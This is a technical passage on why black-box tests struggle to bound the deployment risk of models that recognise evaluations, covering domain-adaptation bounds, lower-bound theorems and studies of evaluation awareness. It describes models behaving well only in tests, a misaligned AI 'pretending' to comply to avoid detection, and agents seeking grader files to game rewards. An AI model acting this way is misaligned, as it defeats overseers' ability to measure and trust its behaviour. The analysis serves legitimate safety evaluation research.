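1. When $f$ is wrong in deployment, either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $R_D(f)$ is at most $R_D(f^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in deployment.
2. That rate is at most $\Delta$ more than their rate of disagreement in tests.
3. When they disagree in a test, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement in tests is at most $R_E(f)+R_E(f^*)$.

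For example, suppose the rules being compared are the four steady rules for refusing requests: always, never, if harmful, and if harmless. Half of test requests are harmful, but only 1% of real ones are. "Refuse if harmful" is always right, so $\lambda$ is zero. It disagrees with "refuse always" on harmless requests, which make up 50% of tests and 99% of real use, so $\Delta$ is 0.49. "Refuse always" is wrong on 50% of test requests and 99% of real ones, and this increase of 49 percentage points is the most the bound allows. "Refuse if harmful" is never wrong in either setting, but the bound only limits its deployment risk to 49%.

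The bound becomes much weaker if the class contains two models that disagree only on prompts that look like tests. Checking whether they disagree then works as a test detector. If this detector flags 95% of test inputs and 5% of deployment inputs, $\Delta$ is at least 0.90. For the model in the worked example, which failed on 1.1% of test inputs and 19.0% of deployment inputs, the bound's upper limit on the deployment failure rate is then at least 91%. With a perfect detector, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out any deployment failure rate.

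This happens even if the model under test never acts on the difference. Aaronson and colleagues object that the divergence can reach its maximum in trivial cases, such as their example of images in which one pixel changes colour, and that real problems almost never meet the condition for a useful bound. A large $\Delta$ is therefore not evidence that a model behaves differently in use. A developer could shrink the class until it contained no detector, but the smaller class may have a larger $\lambda$, and the bound would not cover models outside it.

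Developers can estimate $\Delta$ without judging any responses, which they cannot do for $V$. They train a classifier to separate test inputs from deployment inputs, choosing it from the detectors that pairs of models in the class can form. If the best classifier misses a share $u$ of the test inputs and wrongly flags a share $v$ of the deployment inputs, the estimate is $1-u-v$. For a class of VC dimension 1,000, the formula in the paper requires about 260 million inputs from each distribution to reduce the estimate's margin of error to five percentage points. Finding the best classifier is also computationally intractable for most classes, and a worse one gives too low an estimate of $\Delta$.

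Ben-David and colleagues also consider a developer who has correct answers for some deployment inputs. If the developer judges models by a weighted average of the two risks, with weight $\alpha$ on deployment, this average differs from $R_D(f)$ by at most $(1-\alpha)(\Delta+\lambda)$. With $\alpha=0.9$, $\Delta=0.9$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the difference is at most 9 percentage points. But if the developer has only a small sample of deployment inputs, the estimate of this average becomes less precise as $\alpha$ grows.

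### From detection scores to distances

Studies of evaluation awareness often report an AUC, or "area under the curve". A detector scores each input by how much it looks like a test. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen test input scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment input, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots the hit rate (the share of test inputs above a threshold) against the false-alarm rate (the share of deployment inputs above it) as the threshold varies.

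An AUC gives a lower limit on the total variation distance. "The score is above the threshold" is an event, so its probabilities under the two distributions differ by at most $V$. At a false-alarm rate of $x$, the hit rate is therefore at most $x+V$, and it can't exceed 1. The area under this highest possible curve is

$$1-\int_0^{1-V}(1-V-x)\,dx=1-\frac{(1-V)^2}{2}.$$

An AUC of $A$ can't be larger than this, and rearranging gives

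$$V\ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}.$$

One study of how well language models recognise tests measured AUCs of 0.83 and 0.95, which imply total-variation distances of at least 0.42 and 0.68. With an evaluation risk of 1.1%, the total-variation bound's upper limit on deployment risk would be at least about 43% in the first case and 69% in the second.

These distances are between that study's pooled datasets, which mix many kinds of tests and real use, so they don't describe any particular developer's tests and users. A few very recognisable datasets can raise a pooled AUC, and a developer's own tests may be easier or harder to recognise than the pool.

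A detector's AUC gives only a lower limit on the distance between the two distributions, since another detector might separate them better. A low AUC therefore doesn't prove that the distributions are close, and it isn't enough to bound deployment risk, which requires an upper limit on the distance.

### Reweighting the test results

Importance weighting corrects for inputs that are common in one setting and rare in the other. Each test input $x$ gets the weight

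$$w(x)=\frac{p_D(x)}{p_E(x)},$$

the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in testing. Testers add up the weights of the inputs on which the model failed and divide by the number of inputs. On average, the result equals $R_D(f)$, because the factor $p_E(x)$ cancels.

In the worked example, the model took 5% of test inputs and 95% of deployment inputs for real. Suppose testers could see which were which, and that inputs within each group were otherwise alike in both settings. An input that the model takes for real then has a weight of 19, and one that it takes for a test has a weight of 1/19. Out of 10,000 test prompts, the model failed on about 100 that it took for real and 10 that it took for tests. The weighted failure rate is

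$$\frac{100\times19+10\times\tfrac1{19}}{10{,}000}\approx19.0\%,$$

which is the deployment risk.

Testers who don't know which cues the model uses can't calculate these weights, but they could estimate them by training a detector to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. If the detector is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability $p$ of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, and 99.9% gives 999. Small errors in $p$ therefore change the weights most on realistic prompts, which also count most. If the detector relies on a prompt's topic but the model relies on file timestamps, the weights correct for the wrong cue.

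*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes such a guarantee for trained classifiers. If each input has the same distribution of labels in both settings, the extra error of an importance-weighted classifier has a limit that depends on the classifier's complexity, the number of source examples and the Rényi divergence, a measure of how uneven the weights are. The review also mentions a bound that assumes the risk is small in the part of the target where the source is uninformative. For a test-aware model, that would mean assuming good behavior on inputs unlike the tests, which is what the testers want to find out.

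### The weight ratio

A weaker guarantee needs only a limit on how much rarer an event can be in tests than in deployment. Aaronson and colleagues use a quantity called the weight ratio,

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\inf_{S:\,\Pr_D(S)\ge\varepsilon}\frac{\Pr_E(S)}{\Pr_D(S)},$$

where $S$ is any set of inputs that has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ in deployment. A model that fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment inputs must fail on at least a share $\varepsilon\rho(\varepsilon)$ of test inputs. The theorem of Blumer and colleagues on error-free training then carries over, with $\varepsilon\rho$ in place of $\varepsilon$:

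$$m\ge\frac{C\,d}{\varepsilon\rho}\ln\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon\rho}.$$

In the worked example, the ratio is 1/19. To rule out a deployment failure rate of 1% for one fixed model, testers have to rule out an evaluation failure rate of 0.053%, which takes about 5,700 clean tests instead of 300.

When the evaluation risk is small, multiplying it by the ratio gives a much tighter bound than adding a distance to it. In the example, an evaluation risk of 1.1% implies a deployment risk of at most 21%, compared with 91% from the domain-adaptation bound.

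A small ratio also magnifies any error that the class can't avoid. When no model in the class fits perfectly, Aaronson and colleagues' bound on deployment error is the sum of the lowest achievable training error and $\lambda$, divided by the ratio, plus $\varepsilon$. If that sum is 1%, dividing it by a ratio of 1/19 gives 19%.

If some set of deployment inputs never occurs in tests, the ratio can be zero, and then no number of tests is enough. Aaronson and colleagues think this describes most cases people care about in practice. It also describes a model that classifies every test input as a test and some deployment inputs as real.

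### Certifying several environments at once

A developer may want a failure rate for each of several known environments, such as different countries or kinds of customer. Wu and colleagues ask how many tests this takes. If the environments have nothing in common, results from one don't help estimate the failure rate in another, so estimating $m$ failure rates to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ tests.

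When environments overlap, testers can draw all their prompts from a single distribution $q$ and reweight the results separately for each environment. The cost depends on the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence,

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p}{q}-1\right)^2\right],$$

which is zero if $p$ and $q$ are the same and grows as the weights become uneven. The $\chi^2$-radius $V_\chi$ of a set of environments is the largest of these divergences when testers choose $q$ to make it as small as possible. The theorem says that the number of tests needed to estimate every failure rate to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is at most on the order of

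$$\frac{(1+V_\chi)\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The testers divide the weighted results into blocks, average each block and take the median of the averages, because a few heavily weighted failures could distort a simple average. Each weighted result has a variance of at most $1+V_\chi$, so most block averages are close to the true value.

For 100 environments with a radius of 3, this takes about 25 times fewer tests than sampling each environment separately, ignoring constants. Wu and colleagues also show that testers who draw independently from one such distribution need a number of tests at least proportional to the radius, if no environment concentrates too heavily on inputs that are very rare under $q$. The dependence on the logarithm of $m$ is also unavoidable. For infinitely many environments, testers can use a finite list such that every environment is within a total variation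 distance of $\varepsilon/2$ from one on the list.

The radius can overstate the difficulty. Suppose an environment gives 1% probability to a region whose probability under $q$ is one in a million. This alone raises the divergence to about 100, although the region can change the failure rate by at most one percentage point.

Treating testing and deployment as two environments doesn't solve the problem of test-aware models, because half of the prompts in an equal mixture of the two would have to come from deployment. The mixture has low weights (at most 2) and a low radius (at most 1), but the theorem assumes that testers know every environment and can present any of its inputs to a fixed model. They can't do this in a sandbox that the model recognises. Wu and colleagues leave partly unknown environments for future work, and their results for worst-case rather than average guarantees are mostly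 negative.

### When some tests pass as real

Testers can get a useful limit without knowing any weights if they know that the model takes at least a certain share of test inputs for real. Call this share $c$, and let $b$ be the model's failure rate on those inputs. They alone contribute $c\,b$ to the evaluation risk, so

$$b\le\frac{R_E(f)}{c}.$$

If at least 5% of test inputs pass as real and the evaluation risk is 1.1%, the model fails on at most 22% of the inputs it takes for real. The true figure in the worked example was 20%. Testers don't need to know which inputs these are. If the model treats these inputs as it treats real use, and is no more likely to fail when it suspects a test, its deployment risk is also at most 22%.

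| Share of tests that pass as real, at least | Limit on $b$ if the evaluation risk is 1.1% | Clean tests needed to show that $b$ is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2% | 600 |
| 20% | 5.5% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 22% | 6,000 |
| 2% | 55% | 15,000 |
| 1% | none | 30,000 |
| 0% | none | no number is enough |

Dividing by 0.05 also multiplies any uncertainty about the evaluation risk by 20. With 10,000 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper limit of 2.5% on the evaluation risk, which becomes 50%. With a million prompts, the limit of 1.2% becomes 24%.

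The 5% is difficult to establish because testers need an upper limit on how often the model recognises tests, and written signs of recognition give only a lower limit. Asking the model adds a question that real users don't ask, and its answer may not match what guides its behaviour. If a separate classifier mistakes 5% of test prompts for real ones, the model may still recognise those prompts as tests.

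An AUC doesn't determine the share either, because models with the same AUC can differ in how readily they classify an input as a test. Suppose a model treats doubtful cases as tests, as Volkswagen's software did, and has an AUC of 0.83, with the curve from the derivation above. It can catch every test, so that none passes as real, but only by mistaking 58% of real inputs for tests. If it fails on 0.1% of the inputs it classifies as tests and 20% of the rest, its evaluation risk is 0.1% and its deployment risk is about 8.4%.

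Even if the 5% is correct, the limit may let only the blandest prompts pass, which would make it too low for real use. An estimate made for one version of a model may also be wrong for the next, particularly if training has made the newer version better at recognising tests.

### What no method can do without a link

Each of these bounds depends on an assumption that connects the two distributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions are necessary when a learner has labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled inputs from the target. It considers a small divergence, a small best joint error, and "covariate shift", the assumption that the same input has the same distribution of labels in both settings. A small divergence and a small joint error are enough together, but covariate shift with only one of them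 is not.

One of their constructions puts the source inputs at the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line and the target inputs at the even multiples. The class consists of rules that answer "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it. These rules barely distinguish the two distributions, so the divergence is close to zero. The correct answer is "no" for every source input. For target inputs it is either always "no" or always "yes", and the learner's data are identical in both cases. However much data the learner has, the target error rates of the rule it picks add up to 100% across the two cases, so in one of them the rule is wrong at least half the time.

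Covariate shift holds trivially here because no input occurs in both settings. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues expect the same in realistic problems, where the possible inputs far outnumber the samples and the same input rarely appears twice. This applies to an AI model whose input includes its whole context. The model may treat identical inputs identically, but testers learn little from that if the test never reproduces a real input exactly.

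Reweighting can also do harm. In another pair of examples, the learner again gets the same data in both cases. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and target inputs all lie in a narrow strip at the top of that range. In the source, the answer is "yes" within the strip and "no" just below it. If the target has the same answers, the reweighted learner makes almost no errors, while an unweighted one is wrong on every target input. If the target's answers in the strip are "no", the results are reversed. This second case corresponds to test prompts that look like real use to the testers but that the model does not treat as real use. Giving those prompts more weight makes the estimate worse.

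Even under stronger assumptions, learning can require too much data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the necessary sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if a small class contains a perfect rule for the target. Most of the sample may be unlabelled, which makes it easier to collect. *Domain adaptation* (2012) examines assumptions under which source data can sometimes replace target data, and proves that a learner that must choose its rule from a predefined class may still need target data.

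One approach is to train a model so that its internal representations have the same distribution in tests and real use, and nothing computed from them can distinguish the two. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* proves that such a model must make errors when the correct answers have different frequencies in the two settings. Suppose the model should refuse 50% of test requests and 1% of real ones. It will refuse equally often in both settings, so its two error rates must add up to at least 49%.

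### Declining to answer, or to certify

Two other approaches avoid some of these assumptions because they don't promise a result in every case. One is learning with abstention, in which the system may decline to answer some inputs. A simple version keeps every rule in the class that fits the test results and answers a new input only if all of those rules give the same answer. If the correct rule is in the class, the system keeps it, so it never gives a wrong answer, whatever the deployment distribution.

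Abstaining can leave many requests unanswered. Suppose the class contains both the steady and the switching rules for refusing requests, and the tests show that harmful requests should be refused and harmless ones answered. "Refuse if harmful" fits these results, but so does the rule that refuses harmful requests in tests and harmless ones in real use. The two rules disagree on every real request, so the system abstains every time. Abstention is useful only if few rules in the class fit the tests but disagree in real use. A person or another system must also handle the requests that the system declines. The guarantee covers the answers the system gives, not the behaviour of the test-aware model by itself.

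With testable distribution shift, the procedure receives labelled test inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs. It either accepts and outputs a rule, or rejects and reports that the two distributions differ too much. If it accepts, the rule must, with high probability, have a low error rate in deployment. If the two distributions are the same, the procedure must accept with high probability. This second requirement rules out a procedure that always rejects.

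The domain-adaptation bound gives a simple procedure of this kind, which accepts the model if the best detector in the class can barely separate test inputs from deployment inputs. The procedure still assumes a small $\lambda$ and a class rich enough to include any detector that the model under test might use. If the model recognises a sandbox by its file timestamps and the testers' detectors use only the messages, the procedure can accept a model that fails in deployment. Giving the detectors the timestamps as well would make the procedure correctly reject the model, but the developer would still have no bound on the deployment risk.

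## What black-box tests cannot establish

The test-aware model from the worked example fails on 1.1% of test inputs and 19.0% of deployment inputs. A second, steady model can't recognise tests and fails on 1.1% of inputs everywhere. If testers record only passes and failures, any given record is equally likely for both models. Any estimate of deployment risk computed from the record will therefore be the same, on average, for both, although their true risks are about 18 points apart. For at least one of the models, the expected error is about 9 points or more, however many tests the testers run.

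Statisticians call this a lower bound because it gives a minimum error that no method can avoid. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation are also lower bounds, but they concern a learner who has to choose a rule. Here the model is already fixed, and the testers only want to know how often it fails.

### Models that give the same answers in tests

Black-box testers can also read the prompts and answers, and might notice that the test-aware model's failures occur on the most natural-looking prompts. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that this evidence isn't enough in general to identify a test-aware model. Suppose two models give the same answers in every interaction a test can produce, whatever cues they pick up there, and different answers elsewhere. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the testers' prompts and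 the model's answers. These are the same for both models, so every possible set of transcripts has the same probability under both, and no decision rule can tell the models apart better than a coin toss.

The proof is short because the theorem assumes that such a pair of models exists. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether training could produce both models, and Santos-Grueiro says he doesn't intend it as a universal impossibility result.

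*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a paper on inferring how a neural network computes from experiments, gives a more general version. Suppose a certification method makes a claim at most 5% of the time when the claim is false. If a case where the claim is false would produce the same data as the case where it is true, the method also makes the claim at most 5% of the time when it is true, however large the sample. If the data differ, the method needs a minimum number of trials on average, and this minimum grows as each trial reveals less about the difference. Mahran (2026) similarly argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but can't show that it is unable to draw one unless the model cooperates.

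### Srivastava's bound for random tests

Most test-aware models will sometimes mistake a test for real use, so their records will differ a little from those of a safe model. Srivastava calculates how large the error must be in that case.

His safe model has the same failure rate on all inputs. The unsafe model gives the same answers as the safe one except on inputs called triggers, where its failure rate is higher by $L$, the loss gap. Triggers make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and at least a share $\delta$ of deployment inputs. For a test-aware model, the triggers are the inputs it classifies as deployment inputs. Then $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies as deployment inputs, $\delta$ is the share of deployment inputs that it classifies correctly, and $L$ is the behaviour gap. The testers draw $m$ prompts i.i.d. from the evaluation distribution.

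1. On a single random prompt, the two models can differ only if the prompt is a trigger. The total variation distance between their results is therefore at most $\varepsilon$.
2. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the $m$ prompts is a trigger, and the record then contains nothing that distinguishes the models.
3. In deployment, their risks differ by at least $\delta L$.
4. Any estimate lies on one side or the other of the midpoint between these two risks. If it is on the wrong side, it is wrong by at least $\delta L/2$. When the record doesn't distinguish the models, and each is equally likely beforehand, the estimate is on the wrong side half the time.

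Multiplying these together shows that, for at least one of the two models, the expected error of any estimate is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose the unsafe model classifies 1 test in 10,000 and half of deployment inputs as real, and fails on exactly the inputs it classifies as real. Then $\varepsilon=0.0001$, $\delta=0.5$ and $L=1$. The unsafe model fails on half of its deployment inputs, while the safe model never fails. After 1,000 tests, the bound is $0.125\times0.905\approx0.11$, so the expected error is at least 11 percentage points for one of the two models. Even the unsafe model has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the testers will probably see no failures whichever model they have.

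The table gives the bound in percentage points for other values of $\varepsilon$ and $m$, with $\delta$ and $L$ unchanged.

| Share of tests the model takes for real | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 4.6 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 11.3 | 4.6 | under 0.001 |
| 0% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

If the model recognises every test, more tests don't help. Otherwise the bound weakens once the number of tests is well above $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a test contains a trigger. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, testers find their first trigger after 1,000 tests on average, and about 3,000 tests give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. Srivastava assumes that an unsafe model's answer to a trigger always reveals that it is unsafe. If the model fails on only 20% of triggers, testers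 need about 15,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint from February 2026, and its proofs vary in quality. Its lower bound on error for random tests is correct but could be twice as large. The distances from any estimate to the two true risks add up to at least $\delta L$, so when the record doesn't distinguish the models, the average error is at least $\delta L/2$. In the example, this raises the minimum error from 11 to about 23 points. No larger constant is possible, because testers who always answer "25%" are never wrong by more than 25 points.

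An extension that covers triggers that only sometimes reveal the unsafe model mistakenly assumes that the two models' answers differ by at least a certain amount, but the proof requires them to differ by at most that amount.

### When testers choose their prompts

Red-teamers don't draw prompts at random. They try something, look at the answer and decide what to try next. Srivastava's bound for such adaptive testers, who may send any prompt they like, is

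$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With the same $\varepsilon$, $L$ and $m$ as before, this is about 0.002 percentage points, roughly 1/5,000 of the bound for random tests.

The difference comes from the proof's random placement of triggers over all possible inputs. Any new prompt has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, whatever the testers have learned so far, which makes their skill useless. But a deployment input then also has only a chance $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger. The unsafe model misbehaves on about 1 in 10,000 deployment inputs instead of half of them, so its deployment risk is too close to the safe model's for any sensible estimate to be far off.

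The bound is therefore of little use for assessing a test-aware model whose triggers are rare in tests and common in use. If testers could reproduce real inputs together with their context, half of the test prompts in the example would be triggers. The practical difficulty of matching the context prevents this, and the theorem doesn't address that difficulty.

The proof also assumes that no small set of prompts accounts for much of real use, although the theorem doesn't state this. If all users sent the same prompt, testers could send it once and learn whether it was a trigger, so the bound would not hold. The assumption is reasonable for a general-purpose assistant but less so for a system that answers a few standard questions.

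Srivastava recovers the gap between rare triggers in tests and common ones in use by assuming that testers have limited computing power. He argues that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls the deployment inputs could set off unsafe behaviour that no tester with realistic resources could find by sending prompts.

### Claims that a model never fails

Wu and colleagues, whose $\chi^2$-radius theorem concerned average failure rates, also study claims about every single input, for example that a program always adds correctly or always obeys a formal rule. They represent each input as a string of $n$ bits. Testers may send any $T$ strings, choosing each after seeing the earlier results, and want to estimate the number of failing inputs to within $M$. The theorem says that if

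$$T(2M+1)\le 2^{n-2},$$

no method can do this with a success probability of at least two-thirds for every pattern of failures that a circuit of modest size can produce.

The proof is another two-model argument. A fair coin toss selects either a model that never fails or one that fails on a block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs at a random position. The testers' prompts miss the block with probability at least three-quarters. If they miss it, every test passes whichever model was chosen, and no estimate of the number of failing inputs is within $M$ of both 0 and $2M+1$. Any method is therefore off by more than $M$ with probability at least three-eighths.

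A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs. By this theorem, even 2 trillion tests can't reliably distinguish a perfect program from one that is wrong on 2 million inputs.

Limiting capacity doesn't help, because the blocks in the proof form a class of VC dimension only 2. A block can contain any subset of two nearby inputs, but it can't contain the outer two of three inputs without the middle one. This is consistent with VC theory, which bounds the failure rate. Two million failing inputs out of $2^{64}$ is a rate of about one in 9 trillion. Testers who sample uniformly can establish that the rate is very low, but they can't establish that it is zero or count the failures.

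A block this small could still matter in deployment. The theorem counts each input once, no matter how often users send it. If users mostly sent inputs from the failing block, the model would fail most of the time.

Some classes of program have enough structure to avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. A wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests miss the error only about once in 1,000 times. Nobody has shown that a language model's failures are spread across inputs in this way. Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results to hold for neural networks, but they prove theirs only for circuits.

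### How much evidence a clean result carries

Kaur measures how far a clean result should shift someone's opinion. She compares two hypotheses about a model, that its rate of harmful responses is $p$ and that it is half of $p$. A run of $n$ prompts without harm is less likely under the higher rate by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

Kaur expresses the result in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The table uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The third column gives the probability of the higher rate after a clean run, assuming even odds beforehand.

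| Higher harm rate | Evidence from a clean run, in bits | Probability of the higher rate afterwards | Chance that a model with this rate has a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.375 | 44% | 59% |
| 0.01% | 0.038 | 49% | 95% |

The clean run is strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. It is nearly worthless for distinguishing 0.005% from 0.01%, because a model with either rate would probably have produced it. Reducing the odds of the higher rate tenfold relative to half that rate takes 458 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1% and about 46,000 when it is 0.01%. Comparing the higher rate with zero harm instead would roughly double the evidence from the clean run, but at 0.01% the evidence would still be negligible.

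A single harmful response can provide more or less evidence than a clean run. At a harm rate of 0.01%, it provides 0.96 bits, about 26 times as much as a clean run. At 1%, it provides 2.77 bits, less than a clean run, and favours the lower of the two rates being compared. This is because a model with a 1% harm rate would be expected to give about five harmful responses to 520 prompts.

For a test-aware model, the rate in these formulas is the failure rate in tests. The unsafe model from Srivastava's example fails on half of deployment inputs but only 0.01% of test inputs, so 520 clean results would provide almost no information about it.

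Kaur also extends the calculation to adaptive red-teaming. Suppose a campaign obtains harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A campaign that finds no harmful output then provides 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Testers have to measure the 90% by running the campaign on a reference model known to be unsafe. If the model under test is better at recognising tests than the reference model, the 90% is too high for it and the campaign provides less than 3.17 bits. If safe and unsafe models would behave alike throughout the campaign, it provides no evidence.

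### The argument from imperfect recognition

The results of Srivastava and of Wu and colleagues describe worst cases. Srivastava says his bounds don't imply that typical trained models have such hidden triggers. His bound is also practically zero for a model that mistakes 5% of tests for real use, as the first row of the earlier table shows.

The model in the worked example mistakes some tests for real use, and each of those tests gives the testers another chance to see how it behaves in use. In 1,000 tests, it would fail about 11 times, about 10 of them on prompts it mistakes for real ones. The chance of seeing no failures is about 1 in 60,000. A model with the same 0.1% failure rate in tests and in use would fail about once in 1,000 tests, and would fail 11 or more times in only about 1 in 100 million such runs.

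*Deployment Awareness*, an essay on when misaligned AI systems would misbehave, argues in general terms that a misaligned AI has no particular reason to hide anything if it doesn't notice it is in a test. Evaluation awareness alone is therefore a serious threat only if the AI recognises virtually all tests.

Santos-Grueiro has a bound that supports this reply. A model can behave differently in tests only through what it observes. Let $Z$ be everything it observes, and let $\mathbf{R}$ be the setting, test or deployment, each with probability one half. The mutual information $I(Z;\mathbf{R})$ measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. The probability of any behaviour, including failure, can then differ between the settings by at most

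$$\sqrt{2\,I(Z;\mathbf{R})}.$$

If the model's only clue is a feature that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real inputs, the limit is 10 percentage points. If the feature appears in 95% of tests and 5% of real inputs, the limit is over 99 points, which is too high to be useful. The bound is therefore reassuring only when the model is poor at recognizing tests. A model that recognizes 95% of them is too good at it for the bound to help, even though it still produces many failures in tests.

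Those failures show that the model is unsafe, but not how unsafe it is, since a steady model with a 1.1% failure rate would produce as many. This uncertainty matters more when the developer tolerates a failure rate of 2%, and so treats 1.1% as a pass, than when one failure is enough to stop a release, as it might be for an attempt to sabotage a computer system.

Testers must also notice the failures. Kovařík and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that can comply, openly misbehave, or "pretend", which means pursuing its own aims as far as it can without any risk of detection. The evaluator can't distinguish pretending from complying, so this AI has no reason to comply. If testers had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each of the 11 failures, they would notice about one on average, and none about a third of the time.

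The figure of 11 is also based on the assumption that the model classifies each prompt separately. Kaur points out that if the model classifies a whole session once, all the evidence from the run depends on that one decision, which limits how much the testers can learn.

The problem is more serious if the AI takes its own mistakes into account. *Deployment Awareness* describes an AI that expects it will probably miss some tests, and so behaves cautiously even when it sees no sign of one. According to the essay, deployment awareness, the ability to recognise real use, is more dangerous than people assume. An AI that misbehaves only when it is confident that an input is real will treat doubtful cases as tests. In Srivastava's formula, $\varepsilon$ is then the share of tests that the AI confidently takes for real use, which may be far below the 5% that it fails to recognise as tests. If that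 share is 0.01% and half of deployment inputs convince the AI that they are real, the model is the one in his example, and 1,000 tests will probably reveal nothing. Such an AI would also behave well in the half of real use that it isn't sure about, so its caution reduces the harm it does as well as the chance that tests detect it.

Evaluators already have to decide what to do when they suspect that a model has recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, wrote in a post about the assessment of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that models of that level are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever the tests show. It is unsure whether current techniques alone would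 reliably catch a misaligned frontier model a year later, when developers may depend more on the tests.

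## How much models' behaviour differs between tests and use

An evaluator who suspects that a model has recognised a test needs to know how often that happens and how much it changes the score. These correspond roughly to the two factors in the gap identity, the recognition advantage and the behaviour gap. Most studies measure only one, and they don't agree on what counts as recognition. Some researchers show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Others search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, or change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it behaves differently. A model can seem far more aware by one of these measures than by another.

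### Asking models to spot a test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made an early measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Half were chats and half were agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser. Each half was split equally between tests and real use. Nine models judged whether each transcript came from a test, answering five wordings of the question, and two people did the same for comparison.

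The best model overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83. On agent tasks it reached 0.95, compared with 0.996 for the human reviewers. On chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and people scored 0.81. In their explanations, models cited formatting and artificial web pages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro named specific benchmarks.

These scores don't translate directly into the recognition rates $q_T$ and $q_D$. All the models answered "test" too often, so a model with a good AUC may still misclassify many real conversations as tests. Some models also treated the question itself as evidence of a test, reasoning that only a tester would ask it. A model's answers therefore show what it can work out when asked, which may be more than it works out unprompted.

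The researchers also asked the models what each test was for. When the prompt stated that the transcript came from an evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the purpose 93% of the time and GPT-4o 89%. Claude identified it 84% of the time without that hint, and nearly half the time when the question was open-ended.

Nayan and colleagues repeated the chat classification on 500 transcripts, using 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.714, and models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to guessing. Size otherwise made little difference, with a tenfold increase adding about 0.07 to the AUC. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Letting a model reason at length before answering didn't reliably help.

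Much of the models' ability to tell evaluation from deployment was sensitivity to format. In a second experiment, the researchers used 5,733 prompts that combined two formats, benchmark and casual, with two contexts, evaluation and deployment. A model that relied on format alone would do no better than chance on these prompts. The best AUC fell to 0.622. An instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it labelled almost everything in benchmark format as a test, including prompts from the deployment context.

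An AUC of 0.714 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.24, and 0.622 implies at least 0.13. The higher figure may be at least as relevant, because many actual tests are in benchmark format and most users' messages aren't, so a model that reacts only to format still has a recognition advantage. Volkswagen's software likewise reacted to test conditions without any concept of a test. But if testers change the format, a model that relies on it would lose its advantage.

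### Awareness that models put into words

A model that can identify a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested unless asked. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which placed four models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI laboratory, therefore analysed both their ability to distinguish tests from deployment and their propensity to do so. The usual evidence of propensity is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

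Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, put the rate of such remarks at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Some of those experimental models searched the computer for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the set-up. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios that test whether an agent will act against its operator's interests, and most of the models hardly ever mentioned a test. Even the capable models that did show awareness stopped showing it when the researchers removed instructions to reflect on their own thinking from the system prompt. A low count may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the model.

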